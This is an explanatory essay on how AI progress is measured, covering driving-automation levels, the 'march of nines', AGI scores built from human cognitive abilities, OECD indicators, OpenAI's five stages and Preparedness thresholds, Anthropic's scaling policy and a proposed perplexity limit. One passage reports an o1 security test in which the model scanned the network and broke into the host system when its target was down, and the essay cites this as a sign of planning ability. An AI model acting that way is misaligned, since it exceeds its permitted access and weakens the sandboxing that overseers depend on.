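At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road the whole time and step in immediately when necessary. At level 4 anyone on board is a passenger. The car must detect and respond to hazards, and if a part fails or the car reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle, it must bring itself to a safe stop, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. Both levels apply only under conditions the manufacturer has chosen, such as a highway in dry weather or the streets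 of one city center.

SAE International describes its levels of driving automation as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are labels and a higher level need not be better, more sophisticated or later to arrive. A single car might offer level 2 assistance on the highway and level 4 valet parking. Driverless parking at walking pace may well be easier to build, because a manufacturer can restrict a level 4 feature to conditions as simple as it likes. The levels form an order of difficulty only if the roads and weather stay the same, since a level 4 car then has to do everything a level 2 car does and more.

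Manufacturers assign the level themselves, according to what they designed the feature to do, so it also doesn't measure how well a car drives. A level 4 prototype is still level 4 while a test driver sits ready to grab the wheel, and a level 5 feature keeps its level even if it meets a road it can't handle. A company can therefore classify a prototype as level 4 years before it can send out a car with nobody at the wheel. In September, SAE International (2026) published a revised edition that describes the levels in plainer words and adds that the document is not a safety standard.

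Driverless service came later than its developers had predicted. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen.

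According to Safe Self Drive's consumer guide *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026), level 4 robotaxis were spreading across major cities by February 2026, while level 3, the lower step, was stalling in cars for private buyers. This is plausibly because level 3 needs a person who has stopped watching the road to take over in time, and level 4 does not.

### The march of nines

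Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla, offered an explanation for the delay in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability. Reaching 99% adds a second nine, and 99.9% a third. Superagent (2025), a software company, quotes him as saying, "Every single nine is the same amount of work."

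If each nine of reliability takes one unit of work, the failure rate after n units is 10⁻ⁿ and the success rate is 1 − 10⁻ⁿ. The table applies this to a car that makes two trips a day.

| Units of work | Success rate | Points gained | Failures per 10,000 trips | One failure every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 | 1,000 | 5 days |
| 2 | 99% | 9 | 100 | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 10 | 16 months |
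| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 | 1 | 14 years |

By Karpathy's rule, the steps are equally hard if each step adds a nine to the success rate (90%, 99%, 99.9%). Each nine takes the same amount of work and cuts the remaining failures tenfold. The success rate, which is what people notice, rises by 90 points, then 9, then less than 1, so on a plot of it progress appears almost to stop. The time between failures still grows tenfold at every step.

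The table also shows why a good demonstration can mislead. If customers will accept one failure in 14 years, a car that completes 90% of its trips still has three-quarters of the work ahead of it. The gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where failures have serious consequences, as they do on the road. Where the consequences are minor, one or two nines may be enough to sell a product, though a job with many steps in a row needs more because one error can ruin the result.

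Superagent's own explanation of the rule implies more work than the quotation beside it. In that explanation, each new nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined, so the steps quickly get harder. Four nines would need 8 units of work in total instead of 4, and six nines would need 32 instead of 6.

Karpathy's evidence that each nine takes equal work is his own experience, which is too imprecise to distinguish the two versions. A Korean summary of the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AI Agent가 제대로 동작하려면 10년은 걸린다*, reports that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there and still had more to go. That is roughly two years per nine, but nobody can check whether the nines took equal effort without knowing how many there were. The answer would also depend on how much Tesla spent in those years.

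### Would a general system repeat the pattern?

Games and driving are single tasks, and for most of their history engineers built a separate system for each. Decades of work on chess openings did not help programs play Go. A system that learns generally might apply what it learned on one task to the next, in which case the time that past steps took would be a poor guide to how long future steps will take.

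AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, gives this reply some support. It learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and AI Impacts notes that its creators put its chess rating at just below 3500 in 2017. It crossed the entire human range within hours of training. But unlike driving on real roads, chess has exact rules and a clear result after every game, and a program can lose a million games without hurting anyone.

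Karpathy's account of his own field also gives the reply some support, since a step that had been close to impossible became manageable once researchers had a general foundation to build on. After 2012, he told Patel, researchers trained one neural network per task, and their early attempts at agents that act for themselves came too soon. At OpenAI he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it succeeded by chance too rarely to learn anything. Researchers now train such agents on top of large language models, which already contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, and the agents are much more competent.

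He still expected it to take about a decade before agents could work like an employee, an estimate he described as intuition from some 15 years in AI. A general foundation may well provide the first nines on many tasks at once, while the later nines may well need separate work because they depend on the rare and peculiar failures of each task.

Suppose that 100 tasks each need four nines, and that each nine takes one unit of work. Building separate systems would take 400 units. If shared training supplies the first two nines for every task at 2 units, the total falls to 202, of which 200 are specific to individual tasks. If it supplies three nines for 3 units, the total is 103. If it supplies all four, the total is 4, and the hundredth task needs no extra work. How far a general system departs from the pattern of chess and driving therefore depends on how many nines carry over between tasks,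 which can't be determined from the history of single-task systems.

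## Scores built from human cognitive abilities

For over a century, psychologists have studied how much people's ability at one task carries over to others. They give many people many tests and look for tests whose scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at continuing number sequences also tend to be good at finding the rule behind a row of shapes, both tests probably draw on a common ability. A scale built on such abilities doesn't need a complete list of tasks, because it grades what the tasks have in common. *A Definition of AGI* grades ten abilities and adds up the scores. A Google DeepMind group also lists ten abilities but would keep their scores separate, as a profile. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, has experts place AI on nine separate scales.

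### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from decades of test results. The model has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one person at a time now follow this model, explicitly or implicitly.

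The AGI score has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | from spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
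| Working memory | holding text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling ideas and facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | doing simple things fast | 3 | 3 | 7 |
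| Total | | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. In working memory, images are worth 4 points, and text, sounds and combinations of the senses are worth 2 each. GPT-5 scored 2 for text, 1 for images, 1 for combinations and 0 for sounds. Tests of long-term storage involve a delay. A tester might show the system a film and ask about its plot a week later, or explain a new format for balance sheets and check days afterwards whether the system still uses it. Neither model scored any points for long-term storage.

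*A Definition of AGI* describes the scale's tasks and gives examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can then grade a system by hand with the best tests available. That makes it harder for a company to train a model on the questions, and the scale can stay in use after any benchmark saturates. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that two graders may therefore arrive at different totals.

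As of August 2026, the project's website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model's score would miss some of the progress since then. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI has since produced couldn't raise a newer model's mathematics score. The scale also stops at 100, so it can't describe any step from AGI to superintelligence.

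### Human tests on machines

People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so a few hours of testing reveal a good deal about their untested abilities. GPT-5's results depart sharply from this pattern. It gets full marks in calculus but can't remember what happened the day before, a combination that is rare in people.

Aguilera Briones points out that a standardized test guarantees only that different testers follow the same procedure, not that the test measures the intended ability (construct validity) or that a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person (measurement invariance). For example, repeating a string of digits is a useful test of people because they can hold only a few items in mind, and how many they can hold is related to how well they reason. A language model has the whole string in front of it as text, so full marks may reveal little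 about the rest of its working memory. GPT-4 got full marks for text but zero for sounds and images.

This is a serious objection to reading the total as a measure of general intelligence, but a weaker one to the individual results. A system that can't recall last week's film has a real limitation, whether or not the test would be valid as part of an IQ score. *A Definition of AGI* also cites research in which many AI capabilities rose with training compute, so machine abilities are related, though not in the same way as human ones.

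Strengths in one domain can also hide weaknesses in another, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call "capability contortions". Developers make up for a model's missing long-term memory by feeding it enormous amounts of text at once, such as all the code for a program. This is expensive, and it fails on jobs that build up days or weeks of context. A search tool can make up for a model's tendency to invent facts, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own experience.

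The human theory doesn't settle how to weight the domains either, as Hendrycks and his co-authors concede. Their choice of equal weights matters much less than their decision to add the domains up. If long-term storage counted double, GPT-5 would score 52% instead of 57%, and if it didn't count at all, GPT-5 would score 63%.

### The average and the weakest ability

For example, one hypothetical system could score 90% in every domain, while another could be perfect in nine domains but have no long-term memory storage.

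| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Nine other domains | 90% each | 100% each |
| Long-term memory storage | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 90% | 90% |
| Minimum | 90% | 0% |

Two systems can both have an AGI score of 90 but perform very differently. A system with even scores would make occasional mistakes at everything. One with uneven scores might be excellent at most tasks but have to learn the job again each day because it can't retain what it learns. *A Definition of AGI* gives almost the same example to warn that the total score can mislead, and it recommends publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total.

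Averages let a strength in one place make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this is the wrong rule for general intelligence, since a serious weakness in memory or reasoning can hold back everything else. He replaces the average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s's are the n domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p gives low scores more weight. The result is the geometric mean at p = 0, the harmonic mean at p = −1, and close to the lowest score when p is a very large negative number. The even system scores 90% at every p, while the uneven one falls from 90% at p = 1 to zero at p = 0.

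Fourati's own score averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24% (his domain scores for GPT-5 add up to one point more than the published total). He notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support for his score, because percentages on unrelated tests can be similar by chance.

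A bigger problem is how Fourati handles zeros. A score of zero would make M(p) zero for every p at or below 0, so he replaces it with a millionth of full marks. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% rather than 16%, and its combined score would be about 36% rather than 24%. No test of memory could distinguish a millionth of full marks from 1%, so the 24% is much less precise than it looks.

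The strict rules can also give odd results within a domain. GPT-5 got full marks for recognizing speech and two-thirds for its voice, but zero for rhythm, musical judgment and telling the sounds of words apart. A geometric mean lowers its hearing score from 60% to nearly zero, even though the model can transcribe a lecture.

Still, Fourati is right that the rule changes which steps look big. He considers a future model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on long-term storage. The ordinary average rises by 3 points, a tenth of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Under his formula, the combined score rises from 24% to about 55%, nearly twice the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The minimum is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 30% for the new model.

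Which rule is better depends on the work. Translating a letter needs language and knowledge but no memory of last week, so a system that scores zero for storage can do it perfectly. Looking after a client for a year needs nearly all the abilities at once, so the weakest one may well decide the result. Choosing a single number means assuming some mixture of these two kinds of work, and neither the average nor Fourati's formula is based on a measured mixture.

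### Profiles instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not adding up scores across their ten faculties. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

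Their list differs from the one in *A Definition of AGI* in ways that would change a system's grade. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and the network, although they would measure it separately. Without speed, GPT-5's AGI score would be 60% instead of 57%. It also treats learning and memory as separate faculties, so a system that retains nothing new could be weak in two of the ten areas.

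The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, and the set should cover several formats and include some tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. Developers should not have seen the tasks, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, evaluators give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the group described earlier. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages, with their margins of error, make up the profile. The margins may be wide, since a system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

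Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, lack robust comparisons with human performance. The human sample addresses this criticism. A score of 100 in *A Definition of AGI* represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, and few graduates may fit that description.

Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on one or more faculties would probably struggle with some real-world work. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. These thresholds resemble Google DeepMind's percentile levels, except that a system has to meet them on every faculty instead of on most tasks. A system's lowest score therefore determines which thresholds it meets, even though the profile has no total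 score.

Being human-level on all ten faculties is a much stricter standard than being as capable as a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. In people they are related, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten, so most of the human sample would fail the test for the second profile. At that correlation, about ten people in eleven would also score higher on at least one faculty than a system exactly at the median on all of them.

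The three profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to profile real systems, because many of the best are public and they leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They were working with academics on private tests, and the news digest *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) reported in May that a $200,000 hackathon for new evaluations accompanied the framework. Until someone runs such tests on people and machines, the framework is a careful plan for a scale and can't show whether any step was easier than another.

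### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD did place real systems on its scales, using judgment where tests were missing. Its AI Capability Indicators, released as a trial version in June 2025, cover physical abilities as well as mental ones. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes a five-year effort by a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts, followed by a review by 25 other researchers. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to every aspect of the corresponding human ability (level 5). The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on all the scales could serve as a benchmark for AGI.

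The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts AI, as of November 2024, at level 3 in four areas: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It puts AI at level 2 in the other five: social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; handling objects; and robotic intelligence.

No single system had this profile, because each rating is for the best AI of any kind at that ability. The 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero's surprising strategies in board games, while language models were typically at 2. The ratings for handling objects and robotics are based on factory arms and delivery robots. In principle, nine specialized machines could each reach level 5 in a different ability without any of them being general, so the proposed benchmark for AGI would also have to require a single system to reach level 5 in all nine.

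These ratings describe an earlier generation of AI models. The experts considered a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, but judged such models too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. OECD's *From PISA to AI* left later models such as o3 to the next edition. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but in June 2026 the project page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no new edition of the ratings. The page did present a new measure that compares AI's capabilities with what different occupations require (OECD, 2026). AI came closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and was furthest from meeting those of jobs that need judgment in context, understanding of other people and responsibility.

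The OECD's levels follow the order in which its experts expected AI to succeed. The experts put what AI had already achieved into the lower levels and what remained into the upper ones, and the OECD acknowledges that this is why every rating was 2 or 3. Each level should therefore look harder than the one before. If AI now went quickly from level 3 to level 5, that might only mean that the experts had misjudged what is hard.

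The experts also disagreed about what is hard. Language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence, which is called hallucination. A fix appears only at level 5 of the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, but the ability to evaluate its own knowledge critically puts an AI at level 3 for metacognition. One solution might therefore complete a middle step on one scale and the final step on another. The OECD says it may need to make the scales more consistent.

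### The last points

The two invented systems that score 90 both need 10 more points to reach AGI. Suppose a team using known methods takes three months to raise one ability by 10 percentage points. The even system needs that increase in ten abilities, so one team would finish in 30 months, and the score would rise by one point every three months.

The uneven system's missing points must all come from memory. If someone has already found a good method and it takes six months to build in, the score then jumps from 90 to 100. If nobody has, and the discovery takes six years, the score stays at 90 until then, however much money goes into the other nine abilities. The starting score is the same in all these cases, so you can't tell from it whether the last points will come quickly.

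GPT-5 is closer to the uneven system, and its record so far isn't encouraging. It scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but about 12 of those points came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 as tested didn't have. Scores for long-term storage, retrieval and speed didn't improve in the more than two years between the two models, and those three domains account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 is still missing.

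However, the missing points come in clusters. All 10 for storage depend on retaining new information. The 7 for speed are mostly from tasks involving images, sounds or pointing, which GPT-5 handles slowly. Another 9 are for seeing and for remembering images, and 4 are for avoiding hallucinations. These four problems account for 30 of the 43 points, and solving any one of them could raise the score by several points at once.

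The main disagreement is over whether these problems need new ideas. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that most of the remaining work is "business-as-usual research and engineering". Adam Khoja also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which suggests one possible design for memory, a small add-on to the model whose weights keep changing as it gains experience. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It lists six problems that need fundamental research (continual learning, planning, learning from video, efficient use of data, generalization and reliability) and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them.

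That claim is too strong. GPT-4 got no points for planning and GPT-5 got full marks, although the test used tasks about as big as arranging a two-week trip, far short of planning a year's work. The post has better support on continual learning, since both models scored zero on storage. Those scores don't show that the problem is deep, though a design on paper isn't evidence that it is routine.

In a note accompanying a repost of his essay with Hiscott, Khoja gives his own forecast of a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The score rose by about a point a month in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that pace it would reach 95 around September 2028, so his 50% estimate doesn't require faster progress. But a system with no long-term storage can score at most 90, so reaching 95 requires at least half the points for storage, where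 the score has not risen so far.

How soon a model earns those points could also depend on what counts as memory. Suppose a developer gives a model a notebook file, and the model records each day's events in it and searches it the next morning. *A Definition of AGI* regards looking things up in stored documents as a workaround that can't replace a real memory, so a strict grader might withhold the points. Burnell and colleagues count built-in tools as part of the system and grade only what the system accomplishes, so under their rules a good notebook could raise the memory score within one product release. It would help less with their separate learning faculty, which includes getting better at a skill through experience, because notes on how to do something are often a poor substitute for practice.

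## OpenAI's five stages and the companies' safety levels

A system that does its work with a notebook or a search tool can score poorly on a scale built from human abilities. OpenAI instead grades AI by the work it can do. In July 2024, its executives showed employees five stages, from chatbots to AI that does the work of an organization. OpenAI also has a separate scale for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic has had one since 2023. These safety scales affect which models the companies release and with what protections, but nothing in particular happens when a system reaches the next of OpenAI's five stages.

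### The five stages

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving* described the stages after an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed them. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed the shorter definitions in an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced.

| Stage | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | talks with people in ordinary language |
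| 2: Reasoners | human-level problem-solving | does basic problem-solving as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | systems that can take actions | spends several days taking actions for a user |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | comes up with innovations |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | the same |

The two versions set different standards. A program that books a restaurant table takes an action but doesn't run for several days, and one that searches chemistry papers aids in invention but doesn't invent anything.

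OpenAI's executives said in July 2024 that the company was at the first stage but "on the cusp" of the second. It isn't clear how close that was. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, expected PhD-level AI in a year and a half. But OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, that September.

### Later claims

Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported that chief executive Sam Altman said on September 18, 2024 that o1 was taking OpenAI from the first stage to the beginning of the second. He compared o1 to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and expected improvements as large as those between GPT-2 and GPT-4. This implied that the second stage covered a very wide range of capability, but OpenAI hadn't said where it ended.

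Later prominent claims were about AGI itself. In January 2025, after rumors that OpenAI had built AGI, Altman wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI later began describing AGI as a continuous process rather than a single moment. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". By September, an OpenAI executive was saying that the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an AGI system internally by the end of the year, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*. On November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote about how far superintelligence should be allowed to exceed people.

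These claims are hard to convert into stages. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that AGI doesn't appear on the scale and might be stage 4, stage 5 or an unlisted stage 6. The Decoder equated stage 5 with AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. Even if stage 5 is AGI, being 80% of the way there wouldn't mean having completed four of the five stages, because the stage numbers give only an order.

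Goldman suspected that the vagueness suited OpenAI. At the time, Microsoft's license covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. A published pass mark would have left the board less room to decide, though that doesn't prove a motive.

### Whether stage two brought stage three quickly

At the September 2024 event, Altman also said that the move from level one to level two "took a while", but that the most exciting thing about level two was that "it enables level three relatively quickly". This is plausible, since a system that can plan an answer in several steps should also be better at planning actions.

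Whether he was right depends on how one defines an agent. The o1 preview came about 22 months after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Four months later, in January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which could use a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. If Operator counts as stage three, that step took less than a fifth as long as the one before.

However, a definition loose enough to include Operator also includes AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that let GPT-4 choose and carry out its own steps, though it often got lost. By that definition, the third stage began before the second, so the second can't have enabled the third.

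Bloomberg's definition, which requires a system to work for several days, puts stage three much later. In July 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, did not expect reliable agents until GPT-6, then two generations away. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026. That month OpenAI said its systems could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. If that is enough for stage three, the step took 24 months from the o1 preview, slightly longer than the step before. Counting it as stage three is generous, because "a few days" is how long a person would need and people were still directing the system.

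So Altman's forecast was right for agents that can do something, but not for agents that can be left alone for days. His point about what reasoning makes possible holds up better. In a security test of o1, the machine the model was supposed to break into wasn't running, so the model scanned the network, gained access to the host system and got the information it needed from there. OpenAI had only just placed o1 at the beginning of stage two, but the model was already planning and acting in ways that belong to stage three.

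### The stages as a benchmark

OpenAI has not published tests, a human baseline or a pass mark for the stages. Google DeepMind's levels also lack a benchmark, but they at least specify a percentile and a comparison group. The phrase "human-level problem-solving" does not specify which problems or which humans. Axios warned that the phrase could be as hard to define as AGI, so companies might just be moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another".

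The stages also describe kinds of use more than amounts of ability. The same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, depending on which tools the developer connects to it. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, scored several products from 0 to 5 on how much they direct their own behavior. During a task, ChatGPT with the GPT-5.5 Pro model averaged 1.57, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, averaged 2.29 with the smaller Sonnet 4.6 model. Presgraves attributes the difference to the product, since ChatGPT mostly waits for the next message however capable its model is. The exact scores deserve little trust because he was the only rater, worked from public documentation, and gave the top score to a system he had built himself. Still, a weaker model in a more active product could plausibly end up at a higher stage.

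A system also doesn't have to finish one stage before it starts the next. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946, and mathematicians checked the result, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to ‘increase efforts on developing personal AGI’*. That is an innovation by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't show that the model could be trusted with several days of somebody's office work. An AI might also do the work of an organization without ever solving problems like a PhD, since many grocery stores and taxi companies employ nobody with a doctorate.

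OpenAI's stages, like SAE International's driving levels, seem to be labels that need not form an order. If they have no fixed order of difficulty, it makes little sense to ask whether each is easier to reach than the last.

The upper stages arguably already describe superintelligence, although people often present the scale as a path to human-level AI. No single person can do the work of a large drug company, so an AI that could would surpass any individual. An AI that made inventions no human has managed might too. Even a stage 2 system would be superhuman in speed if it matched a person with a doctorate but worked a thousand times faster.

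This depends on what OpenAI meant, which is unclear from its short definitions. An AI that equals an organization of ordinary people may just be many well-coordinated copies of a competent worker rather than a superintelligence, and the organization could be as small as a corner shop. The argument does show that stage 5 covers both a modest AGI and a superintelligence, which is a serious flaw if anyone wants to use it as an endpoint.

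A loose scale may be good enough for talking about AI in general terms. "Agent" is easier to remember than a percentile, and employees and investors can get a rough idea from it of what the next product is for. The wording also doesn't become obsolete when a benchmark saturates. OpenAI called the scale a work in progress and planned to change it in response to feedback, which is reasonable when nobody knows what the later systems will look like. But the scale is too loose to settle a disagreement about whether a particular system has reached a stage.

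### High and Critical

OpenAI needs more precise boundaries for its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to check models for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 revision sets two thresholds in each of the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes an obstacle that now limits attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

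OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, when it launched the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's system card describes this as a precaution. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model. It limited access to Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

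The short gap of seven months between "possibly High" and "Critical" is fair evidence that these abilities were improving fast. It doesn't measure how hard the step was, partly because the dates depend on when OpenAI released and classified its models. Suppose cyber ability rises steadily by 2 points a month, with High at 40 points and Critical at 60. The true gap is ten months. If the first model released after the High threshold scores 46, the company applies the label three months late and the gap appears to be seven months. If it labels a model High as a precaution at 34 points, the gap appears to be 13 months.

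The dates also leave out how much computing power and staff time went into the newer model. Even a perfectly measured gap would cover only one step, and the 2025 revision has no level below High, so there is no earlier step to compare it with to tell whether it was easier.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An ASL is a set of safeguards, not a grade of ability. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the next set. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

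The only step up so far came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details when such models were closer.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer organizes its requirements by ascending levels. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic instead asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, "rather than AI Safety Levels". Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for protections it already has and promises to maintain or improve. Version 3.4, dated July 8, 2026, still has an appendix of notes on the levels.

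In place of a ladder, version 3.0 has a table of four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- helping expert-backed teams to make new ones, with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19
- having the access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as AI, energy or weapons

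These are mostly different dangers rather than increasing levels of one ability. A system might speed up AI research enormously before it could help anyone design a new pathogen. Only the first two are clearly ordered, because they concern the same kind of weapon.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. One was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) called preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by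 the time they end.

The other reason was that one company might not be able to meet the higher requirements alone. ASL-3 had been manageable, but for later levels, Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which found the strictest of its five security standards "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes no unconditional promise to follow the recommendations.

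The second reason deserves some suspicion, since it frees Anthropic from a burdensome promise at a time of intense competition. The difficulty of measurement is a more convincing reason, because even a company with no competitors would face it. It also means that the date Anthropic moved to ASL-3 doesn't show when its models crossed the threshold, because Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when in doubt.

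Anthropic's experience also suggests that a higher level of capability might take developers less time to reach and still be much harder to make safe. If so, quick progress up a capability scale would leave them less time for safety work as that work gets harder.

### A shared limit based on prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that would apply to every developer and rest on a running score. The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is then

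L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's published scores, which come from held-out parts of the company's own code. The middle column shows each score as a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

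| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | a model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they can better understand and monitor what models do. According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, he expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and worries that safety work will fall behind. But OpenAI hasn't proposed a first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that OpenAI hasn't said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

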